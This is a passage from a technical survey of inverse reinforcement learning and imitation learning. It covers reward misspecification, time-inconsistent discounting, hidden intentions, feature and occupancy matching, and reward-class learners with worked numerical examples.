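| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on entropy only |

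This version of the Boltzmann-rational model calculates an action's value by assuming that the person will act optimally afterwards. The maximum causal entropy model uses the soft Bellman equations instead.

The Boltzmann-rational model is the least affected when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a person picks the best action 60 per cent of the time, however much is at stake. The model wrongly assumes that the person makes mistakes less often when they would lose more reward, but the best policy under the fitted reward function is still correct. A wrong noise level is also harmless, because it only changes the scale of the rewards. However, the policy can be wrong if the person usually does something other than the best action.

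None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, by either test. The only exception for the discount factor is a task where the person's actions don't affect which state comes next. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call the discount factor result somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose this number fairly arbitrarily and it can be hard to determine the person's true discount factor afterwards.

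The 2022 tests require an exact match, so they count even a tiny error as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found, contrary to their expectation, that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct rankings of policies. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. However small the error in the discount factor, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. A guarantee of 0.5 would be of little use, since almost any two reward functions are about that far apart.

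Suppose a student can skip a course, which is worth 0, or take it, which gives her a reward of −94 now and 100 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.95, so taking the course is worth −94 + 95 = 1. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it can fit her choices perfectly with a reward of 91 for starting the course and −100 for finishing it, because taking the course is still worth 91 − 90 = 1. But with her real discount factor, those rewards make taking the course worth 91 − 95 = −4, which implies that she should skip it.

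This is potential shaping with a discount factor that differs from the person's. The shaping terms can be as large as we like, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can have the same effect.

A learner that assumes the wrong transition probabilities can infer the opposite of a person's real preference. Skalse and Abate use the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to step right moves the walker straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose she gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal move. Trying to step right then earns her 1 on average, so she does it often. A learner that assumes the grid isn't slippery can infer that she likes moving straight right.

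Sampling error causes a similar problem. If someone goes left 50.1 per cent of the time in one set of recordings and 49.9 per cent in another, the learner infers opposite preferences from almost identical behaviour. Skalse and Abate don't find this very worrying on its own, because people with almost no preference may be rare. However, requiring the reward function to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a large amount of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, can meet the requirement while the part that does affect behaviour stays tiny.

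All these results are worst cases, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Restricting the reward function can help a lot. If the learner is restricted to reward functions in which the course yields 100 later and nothing else, it infers a cost of 89 instead of 94, which is a modest error. Skalse and Abate also note that a wrong discount factor can be harmless if only one transition in the task has a reward. But the restriction has to be true of the person, which is hard to check from the recordings.

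The errors can also cancel. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when fitting rewards, and then plans with 0.9 in the same task, will recommend that the student take the course, which is what she usually does. The errors can cause problems when someone corrects the discount factor, moves to a new task, or reads the fitted rewards as an account of what she wants. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with that last use, and they consider a true reward function less important for imitation.

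### Modelling hyperbolic discounting

An obvious fix for Alice's case is to build hyperbolic discounting into the model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what this would achieve.

They illustrate the problem with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

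−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has paid, exercising is immediate and the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Economists have known since the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

The model therefore has to specify how the person deals with changing preferences. Skalse and Abate define three types:

- A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan, so they buy the membership and exercise.
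- A *naïve* person makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change it, so they buy the membership and then go home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees the change, so they go home without buying anything.

A learner that assumes exponential discounting misinterprets the naïve person's actions. Buying a membership and going home gives 1 less reward than going straight home, so the learner has to infer that the person made a mistake or doesn't mind paying for memberships.

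Skalse and Abate extended the Boltzmann-rational model to all three types. For the naïve and sophisticated types, they showed that the actions determine the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping. This ambiguity is worse than in the ordinary case. Even a learner that knows exactly how the person discounts generally can't work out the best policy under a different kind of discounting. This holds in almost any task with a fixed maximum length, unless the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away.

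This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the person instead of just predicting them. Alice's actions alone don't determine what she would do if she weren't so impatient, though a system might reasonably try to work that out. Skalse and Abate's work is mathematical, and they leave open which of the three types is closest to real people.

### Memory and hidden context

If a person's choices depend on the past, the learner can add the past to the state. Suppose the walker at the fork goes right on every fifth walk to water a neighbour's plants, which accounts for her two right turns in ten. If the state includes the number of walks since she last went right, a policy can predict every choice, and the log loss falls from 0.50 per choice to zero.

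Adding memory to the state makes planning much harder. A task with a thousand locations has a billion possible sequences of three locations, and a planner that needs a value for each becomes impractical. Memory can also make it too easy to fit the data. If the state includes the complete history, each of the ten walks begins in a different state, and some policy will fit the record perfectly even if the walker chose at random.

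Sometimes the missing information is a fact the expert already knows, rather than something that happened earlier. An experienced driver may know that a van's brakes are worn, while the learner can only work this out gradually from how the van responds. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu, 2022) found that giving a cloned policy the history can make it perform worse in such cases.

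The policy's own actions become part of its history, which can cause errors to persist. In the recordings, late braking was a sign that the brakes were good. If the cloned policy brakes late by mistake, it treats its own action as evidence that the brakes are good and continues to brake late. Swamy and co-authors call this latching. They proved that methods in which the learner practises the task during training are better able to recover from it. These methods require access to the task or a good simulator, which plain behaviour cloning doesn't need.

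### Hidden intentions

People can also change their minds about how to do a task. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, model this with a hidden variable for the person's current intention. Someone who clears a table may intend to take the red block next, then the green one. IDIL (Intent-Driven Imitation Learner) learns one policy for choosing actions under each intention, and another rule for how intentions change. It alternates between two kinds of step:

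1. Use the current model to estimate the most likely sequence of intentions in each demonstration.
2. Treat these estimates as true, and update the action policy and then the rule for changing intentions.

The updates use an existing method, IQ-Learn, which fits action values and does not account for intentions when used alone. The learner must also practise the task during training. Seo and Unhelkar prove that, under some conditions, including small updates, each round improves an approximate version of the objective, but training may settle on a local optimum.

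The IDIL paper tests its method on tasks where the demonstrator visits several landmarks in any order, earning 10 for each new one and losing 0.1 per step. A program produced these demonstrations. The paper also uses 66 human demonstrations (44 for training, 22 for testing) of a task in which a person and a robot carry boxes to a truck. The table gives the best reward each method reached, averaged over three runs.

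| Task | Demonstrator | Behaviour cloning | IQ-Learn | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | 20.6 |
| Five landmarks | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | 27.9 |
| Carrying boxes (human) | −67.6 | −200.0 | −65.6 | −68.3 |

Hidden intentions clearly mattered in the landmark tasks. Two demonstrators in the same place may move in opposite directions because they are heading for different landmarks, and a method that doesn't model intentions can't distinguish these cases. IDIL still fell well short of the demonstrator when there were five landmarks, and it reached 32.8 when Seo and Unhelkar labelled the intentions in a fifth of the demonstrations.

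On the human data, IQ-Learn earned as much reward as IDIL without modelling intentions. IDIL's advantage was that, with a fifth of the demonstrations labelled, it identified the person's current intention 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing. A robot working around someone could use these estimates even if they don't improve its score on the task.

IDIL's main limitation is that someone has to supply a finite list of possible intentions in advance. This is easy for a task like moving a few boxes, but it would be difficult for a person's day at work.

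### Beliefs and bounded planning

The café customer's walk makes sense once we know that she thought the café was open. *Inverse rational control*, a method from neuroscience, includes such beliefs in its model of behavior. Kwon, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow developed a version for continuous actions in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020). The method assumes that an animal or person chooses the best actions according to their own model of the world, which may be wrong. The learner uses maximum likelihood to estimate that internal model and the rewards together.

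Estimating beliefs and rewards together requires solving a planning problem for every combination of the two. Kwon and colleagues made this manageable by training one policy for the whole range of combinations. The estimates also depend on choosing the right range, since a belief outside it can still show up as a preference the person doesn't have.

Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can lead to the same actions. Suppose a customer walks to a café whenever her estimate of the chance that it is open, multiplied by the value she places on a coffee, exceeds the effort of the walk. A 90 per cent chance and a value of 2 give 1.8, and so do a 30 per cent chance and a value of 6. The learner can't tell from her walks alone which combination is correct. Seeing what she does when a sign tells her that the café is open would help, because the learner then knows what she believes.

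Other repairs explicitly model the person's limited ability to plan. Skalse and Abate consider one that counts rewards fully for a fixed number of steps and ignores everything after that. Suppose a chess player looks three moves ahead and takes a pawn, and loses her queen on the fourth as a result. A model without this limit may infer that she wanted the pawn more than the queen, while a model with it can explain the loss as an oversight. But the limit is itself an assumption, and Skalse and Abate prove that even if it is correct, the player's actions may not be enough to work out what she would do with ordinary exponential discounting.

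Steinhardt and Evans think better predictions wouldn't be enough in any case. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the risks, or think he would start again anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his actions well in many imagined situations, so even unlimited data of this kind would support it. Yet most people wouldn't want an AI assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments.

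One proposal is to give more weight to choices that people have thought about carefully, for example after taking advice or trying out the options. This seems more promising than treating every action as equally informative about what people value, but it assumes that careful choices are closer to those values. It is also still difficult to turn into a practical algorithm.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

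So far the person has had a reward function, even if the learner got it wrong. For some goals, no suitable reward function exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three ways to describe what someone wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths that an attempt can take. The rankings may leave some pairs undecided. They proved that a reward function that depends only on the current step can express many but not all tasks of each kind.

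*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction". If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal policies, then left and right must both be best actions in every state that the two policies can reach. Any policy that uses only best actions is also optimal, so a walker who keeps turning round would do just as well, even though the task forbids turning.

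Adding the previous direction to the state solves this problem, because the reward can then depend on whether the walker has turned. Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that check whether a suitable reward function exists for a given task and construct one if it does. The algorithms run in polynomial time, so they are practical for tasks of moderate size. However, they require a description of the task, which a learner with only recordings of a person doesn't have.

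Memory doesn't help with tasks that require randomness. In rock, paper, scissors, a sensible player chooses at random, playing each move a third of the time. The value of a random mixture is the average of the values of its moves, and an average can't be higher than the largest of those values. Any reward function that makes the even mixture optimal therefore makes "always play rock" optimal too.

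The Boltzmann-rational model can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors player's even mix of moves by giving all three the same value. But this explains the mix as indifference, when the player mixes on purpose to stay unpredictable. A learner that maximises the fitted reward gains nothing by mixing, and if it always plays rock, it will lose to any opponent who notices.

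## Must a learner match the demonstrated actions to do the task as well?

The person went left at the fork in eight of ten recorded walks, although the two routes are equally good. A learner that always goes right therefore has infinite log loss. Its squared Hellinger distance from a policy that goes left 80 per cent of the time is about 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. It is a poor copy by both measures, but it reaches the goal on every walk and earns a reward of 1, as the person does.

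The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for maximum likelihood relies on the learner closely copying the demonstrator. The always-right walker shows that a learner can do as well without copying closely. This matters when copying is harder than doing the task, because the learner then uses demonstrations to learn details that don't increase the reward.

However, the walker has to know that the right-hand route is just as good, which ten recordings can't show. Methods that don't copy the demonstrated actions get this information from an assumption about the reward function.

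### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where w lists the weights and μ(π) lists the policy's average discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same average totals therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

Suppose a commuter can choose between three routes:

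| Route | Motorway miles | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 |

She takes route C every day. A learner that tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B averages 6 miles of motorway and 4 lights, the same as she does. It never takes her route, but its expected reward equals hers for every pair of weights.

The totals don't have to match exactly. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1 and the straight-line distance between the two lists of totals is at most ε, the values differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy this close to the demonstrator:

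1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The learner then picks a policy from its list at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The weights in step 2 change every round and only show where the policies found so far still fall short.

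With k features, 2k log(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.05, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to get within 1 of the demonstrator's total reward, which can be as high as 10. This figure is cautious, but it doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. If the true reward also includes something the features miss, the extra loss is proportional to the largest amount missed in any state.

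The learner can ignore any part of the person's behaviour that the features don't measure. At the fork, if the only feature is reaching the goal, any mixture of left and right matches the person's totals. If "took the left path" is also a feature, the learner has to go left 80 per cent of the time, so matching features means matching actions. The method needs the transition probabilities or a simulator, because it solves a planning problem in every round.

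### A game against the worst reward

A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals aims to do equally well. *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) still uses weighted features but gives an algorithm that may do substantially better than the demonstrator.

Imitation learning can be treated as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that minimize the learner's advantage over the demonstrator. The learner could always copy the demonstrator and get an advantage of zero, so its best policy does at least that well.

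Suppose a driver scores 0.5 for speed and 0.6 for safety. We know that more of each is better, so neither weight is negative, and we set the weights to add up to 1. If the learner's policy scores 0.7 for both, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on safety, where the learner's lead is only 0.1. The learner therefore beats the driver by at least 0.1 without knowing how she trades speed against safety. This relies on knowing that more of each feature is better. If she might prefer to go slowly, the opponent could choose a negative weight on speed, and the lead would disappear.

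To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a weight on each feature and computes the best policy for the current weights. It then increases the weights multiplicatively on features where that policy does worse than the demonstrator, and repeats.

### Matching how often each action occurs

If nobody knows the features, a learner can match the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, which is how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) explains that a policy with nearly the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator has nearly the same expected return under any reward function that scores states and actions. This amounts to feature matching with a separate feature for each state-action pair.

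A well-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It alternates between training two neural networks, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The policy practises the task and learns to produce states and actions that are harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, describes the experimental results as impressive compared with earlier approaches, but warns that adversarial training is fiddly.

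GAIL falls between copying the person's actions and letting the learner choose freely. At the fork it aims to go left 80 per cent of the time, because some reward function might favour left, so the learner must still match the person's habit. But GAIL doesn't require a likelihood for every recorded action. A discriminator can only partly distinguish the person from a walker who always goes left, whereas log loss rules that walker out completely.

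### A small set of rewards or a small set of demonstrators

Feature matching needs a list of features, and occupancy matching avoids the list by copying nearly everything. Joshi and colleagues look for a weaker requirement, in a setting where the learner sees a question and gives one answer. The reward for an answer is between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case each answer is either right or wrong. They compare two assumptions:

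- Under the *demonstrator-class assumption*, the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set Π, and the reward can be anything.
- Under the *reward-class assumption*, the reward function belongs to a known set R, and the demonstrator can be anyone.

Guarantees for maximum likelihood rely on the demonstrator-class assumption and require a number of demonstrations that grows with log |Π|. For solutions to mathematics problems, that assumption requires modelling how particular students write, down to their choice of words, whereas the reward-class assumption only requires a model of what makes a solution correct. For example, R could contain every setting of a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. If the network has N parameters of 32 bits each, log₂ |R| is at most 32N.

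If the demonstrator always gives a best answer, the reward-class assumption is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator belongs to a small set of policies. Let Π be such a set. For each policy in Π, define an artificial reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to all others, for at most |Π| rewards in total. If a learner scores at least 1 − ε under the demonstrator's artificial reward, at most a fraction ε of its answers are ones the demonstrator would never give. All of the demonstrator's possible answers are best answers under the true reward, so the learner loses at most ε under that reward too. Any method that works for small sets of rewards therefore also works for small sets of demonstrators.

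The reverse fails because a single reward function allows many different demonstrators. Suppose there are 100 questions with two right answers each. Even if the demonstrator can only give one answer, give the other, or choose evenly between them for each question, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If any probabilities are allowed, the number is infinite.

Joshi and colleagues give an extreme example in which a learner can do the task perfectly but can't reliably copy the demonstrator. Every question has two possible answers, both correct, so a learner needs no demonstrations to get full marks. The demonstrator has arbitrarily picked one answer to each question and always gives it. If there are twice as many questions as demonstrations, the learner has seen the demonstrator answer at most half the questions. On the rest, it can do no better than guess which answer the demonstrator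 picked, so on average its answers differ from the demonstrator's on at least a quarter of all questions. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove the problem, because the list of questions can always be made longer.

It follows that a method which succeeds for every small set of rewards can't do so by copying the demonstrator.

### Two failures of maximum likelihood

Applying maximum likelihood under the reward-class assumption requires turning the set of rewards into a set of policies. Joshi and colleagues prove that each of two natural ways of doing this can fail, even when the demonstrator is always right and there are only two candidate rewards.

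One way is to allow every policy whose answers are all correct under some candidate reward. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the *strict* reward only 0 is correct, and under the *lenient* reward both are. The strict reward is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0.

With 10,000 equally common questions and 100 demonstrations, a policy could answer 0 to every question in the demonstrations and 1 to every other question. This policy is a permitted candidate because all its answers are right under the lenient reward. It gives each demonstrated answer a probability of 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. But it is actually right on at most 100 of the 10,000 questions, so its value is at most 0.01. With a longer list of questions, the value can be as close to zero as we like.

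The policy that always answers 0 has the same perfect likelihood, so a learner that maximizes likelihood could choose either the good policy or the bad one. A neural network trained on a hundred zeros would probably answer 0 to new questions too, so this failure is less worrying in practice than the theorem suggests.

The other way is to keep the set of policies as small as the set of rewards by giving each reward one policy, which chooses with equal probability among all the answers that are correct under that reward. Maximum likelihood then has a unique solution, but that solution can be wrong.

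In this example there is one question with 20 possible answers. Call them y, a₁ to a₉, and b₁ to b₁₀.

| Candidate reward | Right answers | Probability its policy gives to y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | y and the nine a's | 1/10 |
| Reward 2 (true) | y and the ten b's | 1/11 |

The demonstrator always answers y, which is right under both rewards. Maximum likelihood selects reward 1 because its policy gives y a slightly higher probability than the other reward's policy does. That policy answers y a tenth of the time and otherwise gives one of the a's, which are all wrong, so its value is 0.1, while the demonstrator's is 1.

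More demonstrations make the wrong choice look more certain. After a hundred of them, the likelihood favours reward 1 by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. This happens because the model is misspecified, as neither policy always answers y. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood over these even-handed policies still has a guarantee. With enough demonstrations, for nearly every question, it gives at least one right answer a probability of 1/κ or more, where κ is the largest number of right answers to any question. For essays, κ is astronomically large, so this guarantee is little help.

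The example is also unusual because a learner that repeated the recorded answer would always be right, and a language model can easily represent that policy. The two theorems show that a small set of rewards isn't enough to make these versions of maximum likelihood work, but not that supervised fine-tuning of a real network fails in the same way.

### A learner that hedges between rewards

The learner can instead choose answers that are right under many candidate rewards. In both examples above, this works before the learner has seen any demonstrations, because the answer 0 is right under both the strict reward and the lenient one, and y is right under both reward 1 and reward 2.

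When no answer satisfies every candidate reward, the obvious rule is to take a vote among those consistent with all the demonstrations so far. Whenever the vote produces a wrong answer, the demonstrator's answer rules out at least one candidate, so a learner with 1,024 candidates makes at most 1,023 mistakes. However, on some sets of that size, the learner makes at least 511 mistakes.

Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving the candidates unequal votes. Their learner never finds out whether its own answer was right. It only sees an answer from the demonstrator, which may be completely different from its own and still leave both correct. The learner starts by giving every candidate reward a weight of 1, and then does the following for each question:

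1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the candidates that count it as right. Give the answer with the highest sum.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer. Set the weight of every candidate that counts it as wrong to zero.
3. Double the weight of every candidate that counts the demonstrator's answer as right and the learner's answer as wrong.
4. Leave the weights of candidates that accept both answers unchanged.

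The doubling is the surprising step, because the learner's answer may have been fine. It gives more weight to candidates the learner has just ignored.

To bound the number of mistakes, we can follow the total weight through one question. Let A be the weight of the candidates that accept only the demonstrator's answer, B the weight of those that accept both, and C the weight of those that accept only the learner's. The learner chose the answer whose accepting candidates had the highest combined weight, so B + C is at least A + B, which means C is at least A. The update doubles A, keeps B and removes C, along with any candidates that rejected both answers. The new total is 2A + B, which is no more than A + B + C, so the total weight never rises.

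Suppose 1,024 candidates each have a weight of 1. The learner's answer satisfies 600 of them, the demonstrator's satisfies 500, and both satisfy 200. Then A is 300, B is 200 and C is 400. The new total is 600 + 200 = 800.

The true reward always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so it never loses its weight. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the true reward rejects the learner's answer and its weight doubles. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ. A single candidate can't weigh more than the total, which started at |R| and never rose, so

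2ᴹ ≤ |R|, and therefore M ≤ log₂ |R|.

The learner makes at most 10 mistakes with 1,024 candidates and at most 19 with a million, no matter how many questions it faces or how many right answers each question has.

Suppose the learner at the fork treats each walk as an answer and considers three candidate rewards: only left counts, only right counts, or both count. Each reward starts with a weight of 1, so left and right have a total of 2 each, and the learner breaks the tie by going right. The person goes left. The weight of "only right" drops to zero, "only left" doubles to 2, and "both" stays at 1, so the learner goes left next time. When the person first goes right, "only left" also drops to zero, leaving only "both", so the learner can then take either route. This takes one recording of each route, while estimating the person's 80 per cent would take many.

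To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the demonstrations once and saves the rule it used for each question. It then answers each new question with a saved rule picked at random. The learner applied each saved rule to a question before seeing the demonstrator's answer, so the mistakes it made are a fair test of the rules. With 1,024 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the expected share of wrong answers is at most 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound of the same form, with larger constants, that holds with high probability. The demonstrations can come from different people, or from a teacher who chooses each right answer in response to earlier ones, as long as the questions are drawn independently.

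This learner guards against doing badly under any reward function that is still possible, without ever choosing one as the explanation of the demonstrations. This avoids the problem that many reward functions fit the same actions.

### Imperfect demonstrators and several answers

Ruling out a reward after one disagreement would be a mistake if the demonstrator is sometimes wrong. Joshi and colleagues therefore have a gentler update for imperfect demonstrators. Under each candidate reward, the learner works out how far its own answer and the demonstrator's answer fall short of the best one, and multiplies the candidate's weight by

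(1 + γ)^(learner's shortfall) × (1 − γ)^(demonstrator's shortfall).

Here γ is a step size between 0 and 1, not a discount factor. With γ = 0.5, if the learner lost 0.4 under a candidate and the demonstrator lost 0.1, that candidate's weight rises by about 10 per cent.

If the demonstrator falls short of perfect by Δ on average, the learner's value is below the demonstrator's by at most about

√(Δ log |R| / n) + log |R| / n,

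leaving out constants, where n is the number of demonstrations. For a perfect demonstrator the square root vanishes and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Otherwise it can shrink as slowly as 1/√n.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no learner that gives a single answer can avoid this slower rate in general. Its example has one question and two possible answers, one of them right. The demonstrator gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52 per cent of the time, and a learner that guesses is right 50 per cent of the time. To get within 1 percentage point of the demonstrator, the learner has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often. That takes thousands of demonstrations, and the number quadruples each time ε halves.

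When a task has two possible answers and the learner may give both, it can always include the right one without any demonstrations. It only has to make sure that its list covers the good possibilities, and doesn't have to estimate which answer is better. Programmers often test language models this way, by generating several programs and counting a success if any of them works.

Chakraborty and Ma show that the advantage is general. With k answers, where k is at least 2, the shortfall is at most

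(3 log |R| / log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, however bad the demonstrator is. For 1,024 candidate rewards, a shortfall of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, about 4,500 demonstrations are enough with two answers and about 2,100 with 32 answers. Most of the benefit comes from the second answer, and going from two to 32 only halves the requirement.

Joshi and colleagues had already found that extra answers help when the demonstrators are perfect. When their learner gives k answers per question, it fails on at most log |R| / log(k + 1) questions. For |R| = 1,024 candidates, this limit is 10 questions with one answer each and 5 with three.

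The comparison favours the learner, because it sets the best of the learner's k answers against a single answer from the demonstrator. Someone also has to identify the best answer, which is easy if the answers are programs with tests, or proofs that a computer can check. A driver at a junction has to choose one turn and can't try several to find the best.

The same policy might have to do as well as the demonstrator under every candidate reward at once, for example when users want different things. Two answers still give the faster rate in this case, but when the required accuracy is high, adding more answers may no longer reduce the dependence on the number of rewards.

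### The case for likelihood

Joshi and colleagues' learner needs a set of rewards that contains the true one, just as maximum likelihood needs a set of policies that contains the demonstrator's. It isn't obvious where a developer would get the set of rewards. Pre-training produces a language model that writes answers, and Joshi and colleagues don't say how to use that model to build a set of rewards for scoring them.

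A learner can make serious errors if its set of candidate rewards leaves out the true one. Suppose every candidate checks only the final number in a solution to a mathematics problem, but the true reward also requires a valid proof. The demonstrations contain valid proofs and score full marks under every candidate, but so would the right number after an invalid argument. The learner therefore has no incentive to write a valid proof. A learner that copied the demonstrator well would include the proofs, even if nobody had thought to specify them as a requirement.

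The best argument for maximum likelihood is that, if the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every reward function, including ones that no designer has written down. Details of the demonstrations that look irrelevant may turn out to matter, and copying them guards against that possibility.

Making the set of rewards very large doesn't solve the problem, because the bound on mistakes can then exceed the number of questions. For 100 questions with two possible answers each, 3¹⁰⁰ reward functions accept at least one answer to every question, and the bound is 158 mistakes.

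The claim that the reward-class assumption is weaker also depends on a perfect demonstrator. The proof used an artificial reward that accepts everything the demonstrator might say. If the demonstrator is wrong one time in ten, this reward also accepts the wrong answers, and a learner could get the maximum reward by giving only wrong answers. Maximum likelihood still has a guarantee, because a close copy of someone who is right 90 per cent of the time is right about 90 per cent of the time.

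The table shows how the shortfall depends on the number of demonstrations, without constants.

| Assumption | Demonstrator | Maximum likelihood | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of policies | Perfect | log \|Π\| / n | log \|Π\| / n |
| Small set of policies | Imperfect | √(log \|Π\| / n) | No guarantee given |
| Small set of rewards | Perfect | Can fail | log \|R\| / n |
| Small set of rewards | Imperfect | Can fail | √(log \|R\| / n) |

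Computation is a more immediate obstacle. In its plain form, the weight-update learner stores a weight for every candidate reward and goes through all of them for every question. A reward function with ten 32-bit parameters has 2³²⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The learner also has to search all possible answers for the one with the highest sum. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions may be practical, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't offer one. Maximum likelihood has its own worst-case computational limits, but developers already run it on very large models.

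The analysis also treats a complete answer as one action. This suits text, and Joshi and colleagues extend their bounds to other tasks with deterministic transitions. But a driver can't choose every action of a journey in advance, because other cars behave unpredictably. Syed and Schapire's method covers random transitions if the learner knows their probabilities. A 2025 method by Moulin and colleagues applies to general Markov decision processes. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the number of demonstrations it needs for question answering would grow with 1/ε⁴ and with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

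Joshi and colleagues reply that the guarantee for likelihood depends on the assumption that some candidate policy matches the people who wrote the examples. Fine-tuned models still give unsatisfactory answers, possibly because no candidate policy does. They also cite work by Kalai and Vempala to suggest that requiring a match could make a model less accurate.

A learner can match the demonstrator's value without matching the demonstrator's actions. But maximizing likelihood is still the safer choice when nobody can say what the reward depends on. Trying to match only the value is most attractive where correctness is much simpler to describe than style, as in mathematics and programming.

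### When the spread of rewards matters

All these guarantees concern the average reward. The commuter who takes route C meets four traffic lights every day, while the learner that tosses a coin meets two or six. If she chose route C because she likes to know when she will arrive, the learner doesn't achieve what she wanted, even though it meets the same number of lights on average.

Lazzati and Metelli study learners that should match the demonstrator's average return and attitude to risk. They compare the full distributions of returns using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move along the scale of returns to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that, in a three-step task, the return distribution of a policy that depends only on the current state and step can be at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's.

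For example, suppose a courier gets a job worth 1 on half of her mornings and nothing on the other half. Every afternoon she can take a job worth 1 or go home. She takes it only if she earned nothing that morning, so she earns exactly 1 every day. If the recorded afternoon state doesn't include her morning earnings, a learner that matches her actions in that state takes the afternoon job half the time. It also earns 1 a day on average, but it earns nothing on a quarter of days and 2 on another quarter, so the Wasserstein distance between its distribution of daily earnings and hers is 0.5. Taking the job more or less often doesn't reduce this distance.

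To match the demonstrator's distribution of returns, the learner needs to keep track of how much reward it has earned so far. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy based on this total, the state and the step can reproduce the distribution exactly. Their simplest algorithm rounds the rewards to keep the number of combinations of state, step and total manageable, then counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each combination. This algorithm requires the reward function, and their method for unknown rewards requires the transition probabilities.

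Maximum likelihood can also preserve the spread of returns if the candidate policies have the necessary memory and one of them matches the demonstrator. A learner whose complete attempts have nearly the same distribution as the demonstrator's also has nearly the same distribution of returns. But the spread can match even when the actions differ. For example, the walker who always goes right and the person both earn 1 on every walk.

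### When the steps must follow in order

Some tasks require steps to happen in a particular order, which a count of states and actions can miss. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must pick up a stick and then push a bottle with it. The robot learns from one video. It can't clone the actions because the video has no record of them, and it shouldn't copy the timing because the video contains long pauses.

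A common approach pairs the frames of the robot's attempt with the most similar frames of the demonstration video and rewards a close match. This ignores order, so an attempt that goes through the steps backwards can score as well as a correct one. Dynamic time warping allows only pairings that keep the order, but a robot can then reach an intermediate step, wait there until the last few frames, and score as well as one that does every step.

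Huey and colleagues' method, ORCA (ORdered Coverage Alignment), estimates how well the robot has covered the video's frames in order. Let P(t, j) be the estimated probability that the robot at time t is in the situation shown in frame j. The coverage of the first j frames is

C(t, j) = max{ C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j) }.

A frame counts only to the extent that the robot has already covered the earlier ones. The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the probability that the robot is now in the situation shown in the last frame.

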